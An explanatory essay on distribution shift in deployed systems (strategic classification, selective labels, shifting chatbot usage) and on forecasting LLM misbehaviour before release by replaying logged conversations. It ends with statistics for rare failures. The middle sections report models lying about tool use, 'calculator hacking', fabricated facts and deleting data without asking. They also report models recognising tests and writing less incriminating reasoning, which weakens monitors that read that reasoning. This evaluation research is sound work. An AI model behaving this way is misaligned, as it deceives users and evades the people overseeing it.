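People may change their inputs to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and alters her features if the benefit of a favourable decision outweighs the effort or expense of the change. The strategic maximum is the best result Jury can achieve against such responses.

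Suppose a bank lends to applicants with a score of at least 600. Among 1,000 applicants, 500 qualify, and 5% of them would default. Another 100 have scores from 560 to 599, and 15% of them would default. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 40 points without becoming safer borrowers, for example by opening or closing accounts, and they will do so to get a loan. Once the rule is public, all 100 reach 600. The bank now makes 600 loans, and 40 of them (6.7%) default, compared with the 5% it expected from past applications. This is concept shift, because a score of 600 now goes with a higher risk than before.

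A cutoff of 640 would restore the 5%, because exactly the applicants who originally scored 600 or more can reach it. But those who started between 600 and 639 would have to work for a loan they already deserved. To choose this cutoff, the bank also has to know how much applicants will raise their scores, and it can't learn that from its old applications.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the strategic maximum is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Most of this literature assumes that people know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption and studies people who have to estimate an unpublished rule from examples. An applicant who knows only which friends got loans may aim too high or not try at all, so how people respond depends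 on how much of the rule they know.

Some responses to a scoring system are real improvements. If an applicant pays off a debt, her score may rise because she has become a safer borrower. The bank can't tell from scores alone whether applicants have improved or manipulated their scores, so it has to wait and see who repays.

### Decisions determine which outcomes the records contain

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. This is called the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, argues that the problem is difficult mainly because the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

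Suppose the bank wants to test a new model on its 600 loans and 400 refusals. The new model would have approved 550 of the 600 loans, and 25 of those 550 defaulted. It would also have approved 100 of the people the bank refused. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have defaulted, so the new model's default rate could be anywhere from 3.8% (25 of 650) to 19.2% (125 of 650).

Evaluators often narrow such a range by assuming that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same recorded details. This assumption fails if loan officers acted on something the records omit, such as a payslip that looked forged. The bank could instead lend to a random tenth of the people it would normally refuse and measure how many default. With 40 such loans and a default rate near 20%, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the bank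 would lose money on roughly eight loans.

If a bank's model wrongly rates everyone in some group as too risky, retraining doesn't correct the error, because the bank refuses them all and receives no repayments that could prove the model wrong. The model's record on the loans the bank did approve may still look excellent.

A decision can also change an outcome that is recorded. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, of whom 80 would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records then show 40 cases among the 100, so a tester would count 60 false alarms when there were only 20. A model retrained on these records would assign a lower risk to the same symptoms. If staff then treated fewer patients with those symptoms, more of them would develop sepsis.

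### Users bring new tasks

A chatbot's inputs depend on what people decide to ask, not on a fixed set of applicants or patients. A more capable chatbot may attract requests that nobody would have sent to its predecessor.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed early picture in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, took one message from each and had a language model classify it. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages grew from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

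The mix of topics also changed between July 2024 and July 2025. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, while requests to create or analyse images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%. Writing fell by 12 percentage points and information seeking rose by 10. An evaluation set built to match the July 2024 mix would therefore have had about 19% of its cases in the wrong topics a year later.

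Some of those movements look smaller in OpenAI's later *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers individual accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compared the two series.

| Share of messages | 2025 paper, July 2024 to mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 to June 2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% to 24% | 34.1% to 25.7% | 21.4% |
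| Seeking information | 14% to 24% | 16.7% to 18.3% | 20.2% |

Over nearly the same period, information seeking rose by 10 points in one series and by 1.6 in the other, even though both used the same classifier prompts. Sampling may explain part of the gap. Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations and then one message from each, whereas Signals samples a million messages a month, so long conversations probably carry more weight in Signals. Signals also puts work at 32.2% of messages in September 2026, compared with the paper's 27% for June 2025, but this difference may come from the method rather than a recovery in work use.

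New products can redirect requests. Anthropic's Economic Index report for March 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) found that the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on the Claude.ai website since August 2025 and risen by 14% in traffic through Claude's developer API. Much of the coding had moved to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An evaluator who saw only the website's logs could conclude that people wanted less help with code. Chatterji and colleagues suspect a similar explanation for the decline in technical help on ChatGPT.

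The product also affects how people ask. According to the June report in the same series (Anthropic, 2026), half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produce a blog post or article have 13 or more rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single prompt. Claude Code users also left more decisions to the model, even when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the underlying model. But people choose which product to use, so differences between users may explain some of the gap.

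### Why usage data can't isolate the model's effect

Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to students' winter holidays and notes that more casual users were signing up from about February. The February sample also began three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a major model, and coincided with the release of the next one. An earlier Anthropic report also describes usage changing alongside better models, new features and a broader user base. Because these possible causes overlapped, comparing usage at two dates can't show how much each contributed.

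A system's users change from one year to the next. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people aged 35 and over increased their share of messages by more than 10 percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. Usage also differs by subscription. Mikolaj's *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?* cites OpenAI data in which work accounts for 24.7% of messages on the free plan and 68.1% on Pro, a paid plan. A price cut could therefore change the overall share of work messages even if no individual asked for anything new.

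Following groups of users who signed up at the same time helps separate changes in who uses a system from changes in how people use it. Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the shift away from work happened within such cohorts, and that the earliest users' non-work share closely tracked that of all users. This is evidence that newcomers alone did not cause the shift. At least two explanations remain: the models improved, and people gradually discovered what the existing models could do. Chatterji and colleagues offer both explanations for the growth in messages per user.

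Cohort data can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of users' experience if both act steadily. Suppose the non-work share rises by 1 point a month for everyone, whenever they signed up. One possible explanation is that better models draw out more personal requests, at 1 point a month, and experience makes no difference. Another is that the models have no effect, each user's share rises by 1 point with every month of experience, and each month's newcomers start 1 point higher than the last month's did. The date always equals the sign-up date plus the time since sign-up, so both explanations predict the same share for every user on every date, and the effect of the models is not identifiable from these data.

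Comparing old and new users at a single date is even riskier. In Anthropic's data, people who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. This gap may not be an effect of experience, since early adopters may have been more technical from the start, as Anthropic points out, and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. If experience did explain the gap, people would be using Claude less for personal matters over time, the opposite of what the ChatGPT cohorts did.

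Some measures of use would rise even if users' habits stayed the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months of signing up, users doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried. That count is cumulative, so it can't fall. If someone steadily sends 50 messages every four weeks, and 1% of them are about cooking, the chance that they have sent at least one about cooking is about 39% after four weeks and 96% after six months.

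Sudden changes are easier to attribute. Requests for images and other media spiked in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, then fell but stayed above their earlier level. Gradual learning or a slow change in the user base would not produce a jump in that month. But the features and the publicity about them arrived together, so it's unclear from the data which mattered more. A developer could find out by giving a new feature or model to a random half of users first and comparing what the two halves ask for.

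### How large the effects are

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. Even if so, the effects may be too small to matter, and researchers have measured them in few real settings. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, attributes the lack of measurements to organisations observing only the distribution that their own deployed model produces, and to people possibly responding slowly. Loan applicants, for example, might take years to change their finances before reapplying.

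Most experiments combine real data with an assumed response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation starts from real loan records and assumes that each applicant shifts every feature she can manipulate by ε times the weight the model gives it. Such a simulation can test whether retraining converges for a given ε, but the researchers chose ε, so the results provide no evidence of how large it is in real lending.

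Many of these effects may be small. One small lender's decisions will hardly change how people across a country manage their debts. If the coefficient in the forecasting example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the first forecast would miss by 0.5 and the second by only 0.025, so a single retraining would solve the problem. But few measurements exist to support a general claim that the effects are small, and a short study will underestimate a slow response. If people adjust at a steady pace over a year, a one-month study will measure only a twelfth of the final effect.

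*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites research on three real cases in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. A bank's assessment of a client's creditworthiness determines the interest rate, which affects the client's finances. House-price estimates by the property website Zillow influence sale prices, and teachers' expectations affect how well pupils do. In all three, the prediction reaches someone who can act on it directly, so these cases are weak evidence about predictions that few people see or can act on.

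Measuring a system's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework compares models with one another but not with having no model. The paper defines the difference between having the system on and off as a separate deployment effect. Perdomo and colleagues' framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, which is doubtful for chatbots whose users are still learning what to ask.

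The cleanest way to estimate a deployment effect is to switch the system on for one random group of people and leave it off for another. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, detecting a shift of 0.5 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,570 people in each group. Comparing outcomes before and after launch needs no control group, but it cannot separate the effect from any outside drift over the same months.

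Random assignment by person is unreliable when people affect one another. If half of a city's drivers see a forecast of a jam and leave the motorway, the other half will find it clearer. Both groups then save time, and comparing them hides much of the benefit. The tester would have to randomise whole cities instead, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

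## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

When developers test a new model on conversations logged under an old one, they measure its behaviour on inputs that users sent to the old model, which may differ from those the new model will receive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) estimated how much this matters for ChatGPT by comparing such tests with behaviour after release. They call their method deployment simulation.

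### From old conversations to a forecast

The method starts with a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and deletes everything after it. The prefix can contain several earlier exchanges. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.

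An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They use a fixed grading prompt for each kind on the list, and the forecast for that kind is the share of replies that the grader flags. If OpenAI releases the model, they run the same graders on its live replies and compare the results with the forecasts.

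Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves, and the old model falsely claims to have checked a timetable. In a replay, researchers discard that answer, give the new model the same question, and record whether it makes a similar claim. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X's replies to conversation prefixes from model Y's deployment, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answers messages people sent to GPT-5.2.

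The researchers compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. For the first, they assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For the second, they used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of messages from ordinary use that had led earlier models to misbehave. Models fail far more often on such hard prompts than in ordinary use, so for each category the researchers fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on the prompts to their failure rates in ordinary use, both on a logarithmic scale. Each line was fitted to data from only three models.

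### Which forecasts were made in advance

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all using the "Thinking" versions. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime and false claims about completed work. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

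Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the researchers knew the outcomes. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The revised forecasts therefore can't have been fitted to those results, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

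After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered figures. One had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the mistakes reduced the apparent advantage of deployment simulation in both comparisons. The table gives the p-value (the chance of an advantage at least as large if the two methods were equally good) at each stage.

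| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the pipeline change | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the no-change forecast, and it beat the hard prompts only after the pipeline change. Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the last corrections.

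### Directions and rates

Simulation was better than hard prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Nine kinds of disallowed content have hard prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

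The 13 cases are less decisive than the percentages suggest. Simulation was right in all five where the methods differed, but three of those concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the hard prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which was counted as wrong. In the 14 comparisons where rates moved less, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times. A developer can't know before release which rates will move a lot, so all 27 comparisons together give a fairer measure of how well each method forecasts direction. Simulation was right in 20 of them (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%).

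OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecast rates. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size gives a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release.

Neither figure is evidence that the simulation detected changes. For GPT-5.4, the simulation and a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates both have a median error of about 1.5, based on the published rates. Their correlations with the outcome are about 0.88 and 0.87 respectively. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome.

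Individual categories show where the simulation helped and where it failed.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast almost exactly the threefold rise in lying about tools, which includes inventing search results. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate.

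The registered test scored each forecast rate p against the K flagged replies among N live ones:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The loss is lowest, on average, when p is the true rate, and it grows as the observed count becomes less likely under the forecast. Errors on common misbehaviours add the most to it. Simulation's overall loss was 0.00065 higher than the no-change forecast's. Most of that difference came from calculator hacking, which added 0.00057, since a decrease of 0.00097 on lying about tools almost cancelled an increase of 0.00100 on fabricated facts. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories.

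As with directions, the result depends on how far the rates moved. Measured by the factor of error, simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. The no-change forecast is hard to improve on when rates move little, but developers can never use it to predict that something is about to get worse.

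The audit for unlisted misbehaviour had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found afterwards that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4's live conversations and concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only positive evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

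### Old prefixes or an unrealistic test

A forecast can be wrong because people have started to bring different conversations, or because the test environment doesn't work like the live product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Prefixes and model then match real use, so any remaining gap from the live rate comes from the environment. The gap between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 comes from the prefixes, since the model and the environment are the same in both. Multiplying the two ratios gives the whole error:

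forecast / live rate = (rate in 5.4 → 5.2 / rate in 5.4 → 5.4) × (rate in 5.4 → 5.4 / live rate).

Suppose the forecast is 10, the same-model replay gives 20 and the live rate is 40. The old prefixes and the environment each halve the estimate, so the forecast is a quarter of the live rate. If the three rates are instead 20, 10 and 20, the old prefixes double the estimate and the environment halves it, so the forecast is right only because the two errors happen to cancel.

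The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools that depend on the outside world, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

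Before a release, a developer could run part of this check by having the current model replay its own past conversations. If calculator hacking were far less common in the replay than in live use, the forecast for the next model would deserve little trust. A close match would be weaker evidence that the forecast is sound, because the next model may use its tools differently and expose other faults.

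The small error from old prefixes is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in a model's abilities, which may lead users to bring it new tasks.

More recent prefixes might have reduced the error further. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, 40 days before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. The researchers chose a long window for breadth, but later found that rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, which is a reason to use recent data. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so some of the variation may not come from users.

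### Replaying work that uses tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. A developer usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last stage of tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out. The simulator could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from the date of the session, and look up past responses to similar calls. It also had read-only access to some network services.

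The researchers measured realism by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation and asking it to pick the real one. This judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result holds for that judge, and a different one might find differences it missed.

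Realistic responses don't guarantee accurate misbehaviour rates, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI describes the resulting rates as only just within the error bars of the real ones. It forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Companies that build on language models use simpler simulations to find faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank. During these tests, the agents' tools return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up. Nubank uses them to decide which versions to try live and doesn't claim that they reproduce real use exactly.

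### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model will behave well only when it treats the conversation as a test. Evaluation awareness is also a failure of representativeness, because a model that can tell test cases from live inputs has found a difference between them, as the classifier in a two-sample test does. If the model's behaviour depends on that difference, its score measures only how it behaves in tests.

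Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
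|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier would be right 97.3% of the time on an equal mix of live conversations and SWE-Bench tasks, but 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, on an equal mix of live and simulated conversations. It mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The live conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

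GPT-5.2 was not trained to spot replays, and a classifier trained to do so might succeed. Recognisable tests can still be informative, since a model that solves programming tasks in a test may solve similar ones in deployment.

Ivanov, who also designs tests for scheming, points out that it does no harm if models suspect a test all the time, provided they can't tell tests from real use. If a model mentioned being tested in half of its live conversations and half of its simulated ones, an evaluator would have no reason to expect it to behave differently after release.

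Evaluation awareness can grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, which covers work done with OpenAI, reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model from a single training run. A later version may therefore classify test cases as tests even if an earlier version treated them as ordinary work.

More recent simulations have matched real use less closely. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so the 0.76% is not a clean baseline. OpenAI prefers the head-to-head test of realism, in which the judge model picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time.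 This is lower than the 49.5% for GPT-5.5, but a different model judged that test.

The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Serious misbehaviour means acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion of a test therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out an effect from suspicion that the models didn't write down.

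Part of the improvement could also come from how misbehaviour is detected, since the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but wrote about it half as much, the number of flags would still fall.

Awareness was much higher in tests built by outsiders. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it stated in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

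### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations. WildChat's creators collected the chats from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

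Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. These results are modest, but an outsider who doesn't know the previous model's live rates can't use them as a forecast for the new model.

Averages hide large differences between categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar analysis on five models and found that 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. For the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat has few conversations involving agents. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote at most two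 messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, Sheahan and Carroll found that predictions of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

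A public set of prompts also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge them. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, their ranking and Petri's had a correlation of 0.973. They concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this is a poor test for such a bias, and the agreement with Petri is better evidence against it.

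### Traffic and errors that the comparison misses

The main study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. They applied the same filters to the live conversations they used as the outcome, so a close match between forecast and outcome is no evidence about the excluded traffic. If GPT-5.4 misreported the contents of attached files twice as often as GPT-5.2 did, the increase would appear in neither the forecast nor the outcome.

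Each replay also ends after one reply from the new model. The sample includes messages from late in long conversations, but the old model wrote the earlier replies in them. A new model that gradually encourages a user's delusion would therefore start each replay from its predecessor's more careful answers. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. Detecting misbehaviour too rare to appear in the sample requires other methods.

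Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates comparable, but comparing them doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 100 of every 100,000 harmless replies, and a new model doubles the true rate of some misbehaviour from 10 to 20 per 100,000. The measured rate rises from about 110 to 120. The forecast could match the live measurement exactly, and neither would show the doubling. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, but it chose the categories, wrote the grading prompts and holds the private conversations. An outsider would need access to a sample of those conversations, with the users' consent, to measure the grader's error rate.

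## Rare failures and the size of a representative sample

A set of replayed conversations can match live use almost perfectly and still contain no example of a failure that happens once in a million replies, because the set is too small. This can happen even if a tester draws every case at random from the deployment distribution and grades each one correctly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

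(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n independent cases produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 1,000 cases, the limit is about 0.3%, which would be 30,000 failures a day in a service with 10 million daily uses.

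| Random cases, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is the highest rate that the test does not rule out, and the true rate may be zero. But to rule out more than one failure a day, a developer would need to run 30 million test cases without a failure before release, which is as many cases as the service handles in three days.

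A single failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer fixes the fault and the new version passes the same 1,000 cases, the bound doesn't return to 0.3%, because the developer used those cases to build the new version. Restoring the 0.3% bound requires a pass on 1,000 new cases. Grading errors also loosen the bound. If the grader misses half of all failures, the true rate could be as high as 6/n even when the grader records no failures.

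The rule also assumes that cases are independent, but testers often write many variants of one prompt. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of variants and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide when failures are rare.

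Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response, which is what users experience, could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

### Testing in proportion to use

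Software engineers faced the same problem decades before chatbots. John Musa, who worked on software reliability at Bell Labs, recommended testing by operational profile, a list of the operations users carry out and the probability of each. If 60% of a telephone exchange's work is connecting local calls and 0.1% is transferring calls to an operator, testers draw their cases in those proportions. The failure rate in testing then estimates the rate users will experience, and the faults that would trouble users most often tend to appear first. But rare operations get few tests, however serious their failure would be. A run of 10,000 cases would include only about ten transfers to an operator.

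Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined the limits of this kind of testing. They required test cases to be statistically representative of operational use, and noted that engineers had achieved this in some industrial projects and later confirmed their predictions. They also stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system may crash often at one site and rarely at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other.

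Even with a correct profile, testing brings diminishing returns. Testers of one command-and-control system fixed each fault as it appeared. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one removes a smaller risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

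They then asked what a tester can conclude from a period with no failures at all. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50% and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would need to have already observed a billion, which is about 114,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, since by a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years.

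A tester can start with some evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier products. But if all of ten earlier products met their reliability target, and the tester had no prior opinion about the developer, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. The one-in-twelve chance that it won't is far too high for an aircraft. In one worked case, a tester who can run only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system has even odds of running a million hours without failure must already nearly believe this before testing begins.

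### Test miles for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied these methods to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

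That is the minimum, since it assumes perfect driving. Estimating a failure rate requires observing failures. The standard error of a count of x rare events is about √x, so a 95% confidence interval of ±20% requires 1.96/√x = 0.2, which gives x = 96. This number is the same for any rare event, but rarer events take more miles to observe. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that a few million injury-free miles would be enough to demonstrate an acceptable injury rate.

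Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had reported 220.6 million through March, so the fleet now adds about 51 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take another 42 years.

Waymo's evidence on serious injuries is already strong. The company reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That 95% reduction is too large to be chance. But the comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just approach the standard of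 95% confidence.

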